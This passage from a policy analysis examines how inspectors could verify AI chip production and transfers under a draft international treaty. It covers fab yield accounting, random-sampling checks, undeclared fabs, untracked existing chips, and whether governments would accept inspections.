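Finally, the draft treaty requires transfers of AI chips to be recorded. It requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, approval from the treaty's technical body, and an updated register from each country at least every 90 days. Today's sales channels would make this difficult. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the think tank IAPS considers it infeasible to follow every exported chip through all the server makers, distributors and resellers that may handle it. It proposes that auditors trace a random sample through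 contracts, shipping documents and the receiving site's records. IAPS notes that the United States has no system for accrediting outside auditors for this. A treaty would make tracing easier by requiring any sizeable group of chips to go to a declared data centre.

### How much could go missing?

One example is a production line that processes 20,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies per wafer, a 70% yield and two dies per accelerator.

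| Item | Monthly total |
|---|---|
| Dies made | 1,200,000 |
| Dies that fail | 360,000 |
| Dies that pass | 840,000 |
| Accelerators | 420,000 |

If inspectors cannot account for 1% of the output, they have lost track of 4,200 accelerators. Making that many takes the good dies from 200 wafers, which fit in eight carriers.

The 4,200 missing accelerators are far too many for the draft treaty, which would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 calculations. If each missing accelerator were only as powerful as an H100, and all 4,200 worked together as efficiently, they would reach that total in less than three days. The missing accelerators might also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts,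 or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

Whether inspectors could get the unexplained difference below 1% depends on how they use the yield records. Baker gives no error rate for such records, and there seems to be no good public figure. Chance alone would add little to the difference. If each die passed or failed independently, the number of good dies would typically vary by about 500 a month (the square root of 1,200,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), enough for 250 accelerators.

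Yields also change as engineers improve a process, and these changes are much larger. Samsung's reported 2nm yield, for example, rose by roughly two percentage points a month between mid-2025 and mid-2026. On the example line, two points amount to 24,000 good dies, enough for 12,000 accelerators. An inspector who estimated this month's output from last month's yield could easily overlook a theft of 4,200.

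Inspectors therefore have to count the failed dies instead of estimating them. A cheating owner could then label good dies as failures and remove them later, but random testing should expose this quickly. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check:

checks = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired chance of finding at least one bad item, M the number of bad items and N the total. If the owner hid 8,400 good dies among 360,000 real failures, inspectors would need to test only about 100 to have a 90% chance of finding one. The same formula applies to the register. If 4,200 of 420,000 registered accelerators had disappeared, about 230 random checks would give a 90% chance of noticing.

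The tests are less decisive than the formula suggests, because a die that fails one product's standard may still work with some of its circuits switched off. Inspectors would therefore find usable dies even among failures the fab had reported honestly. Destroying every failed die under supervision is safer than arguing about which ones are usable, but the fab would lose the dies it now sells in cheaper products.

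The memory maker's records provide a second check. Making 4,200 accelerators with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each takes 33,600 stacks, so anyone hiding the accelerators would have to falsify those records or find another source of memory. The packaging company's records would also have to agree. Combining these records could plausibly bring the error well below 1%, but inspectors would have to try it in a working fab to find out how far.

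A complete halt to AI chip production would remove most of the need to count chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on new AI chips, in which rivals could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab had shut down. This works best if the whole fab closes. If it keeps making phone chips, inspectors still have to check what is on its wafers.

### Undeclared fabs and existing chips

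Careful accounting at declared fabs can't detect chips made at a fab that a country hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too big and complex to hide. They expect this to remain true for some years. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, older and simpler fabs will become more of a concern.

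Satellite images can show a fab, but inspectors may have to go inside to learn what it makes and for whom. National intelligence agencies would probably have to tell them where to look. Baker found that the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from such agencies in three of the four countries where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities.

At first, existing chips are a larger gap in monitoring than unexplained production. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The remaining 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. An unexplained 1% at the example line comes to about 50,000 accelerators a year.

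Counting new chips at the fab is still useful. Without that count, the number of untracked chips would keep growing, and old chips eventually wear out or become too inefficient to be worth running. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Monitoring that started before the ban would limit how many they could hide.

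### Does dedicated capacity help?

Inspectors could check the accounts of a fab that makes one product much more easily, because every wafer carries the same number of dies and there is only one yield to track. At a fab that TSMC shares among many customers, they would have to keep many sets of accounts and watch for wafers moving between them.

Inspectors can also use a supply contract as an independent forecast of output. If a customer must pay for 10,000 wafers a month and the fab declares 6,000, someone needs to explain the other 4,000. Slow demand may be the reason, but inspectors would know to investigate the gap.

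Published contract values are too vague for monitoring AI chip production. Tesla's contract with Samsung could cover 550,000 wafers or 825,000, depending on the price per wafer, and Nvidia's commitments do not separate wafers from memory. Inspectors would need the confidential volumes, so a treaty would have to override the contract clauses that keep those volumes secret.

Monitoring depends more on how many companies are involved than on how many products they make. When separate companies make the processors, the memory and the package, each keeps records so that it can bill the next. To keep 200 wafers secretly, a foundry would have to hide them from the customer that had paid for them or buy extra blank wafers unnoticed. If SpaceX and Tesla ran Terafab themselves, most of these sales would become internal transfers. Inspectors would then have few outside records between the supplier's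 count of blank wafers and the operator's count of finished accelerators.

Separate companies also provide less of a safeguard when they answer to the same government. If China decided to cheat, it could order SMIC and Huawei to keep matching false accounts. Records from a Taiwanese foundry, a South Korean memory maker and an American designer would be much harder to falsify together. A dedicated fab makes an honest owner's accounts easier to check, but it also makes false accounts easier to produce if it brings the whole supply chain under a single owner or government.

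### Would governments agree?

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and the United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Monitoring fewer than 20 fabs would take a small staff by comparison, even with inspectors present around the clock.

Persuading governments to admit foreign inspectors is much harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They hope countries would join because members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to them. Barnett (2026) points out that governments may still refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. Inspectors then could not confirm where every chip ended up, even if the fabs kept accurate records.

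A country may also hesitate to accuse another of breaking the agreement. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes an AI inspection body modelled partly on the one for chemical weapons. It argues that countries have not called for challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. It therefore suggests that anomalies in data, such as semiconductor exports or electricity use, should trigger an inspection automatically. Small countries would then not have to accuse a large one, but the large one could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

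Baker's history suggests starting modestly, since each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one. The US foundry rule already requires quarterly reports on some designers' chips, although only the US government receives them. Governments could begin by exchanging national production totals and add inspections later. The totals would prove little on their own, but inspectors could then check whether they were accurate.

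There is no public sign that the US–China talks on AI in 2026 produced any commitment to monitor chip production, or that AI companies made one that year. The United States has organised a group of friendly countries around the chip supply chain, called Pax Silica. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, the US State Department launched the initiative in December 2025, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026. The countries that announced it include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and memory. They could coordinate export controls through it, but China was not among them, so it gives neither the United States nor China a way to inspect the other's fabs.
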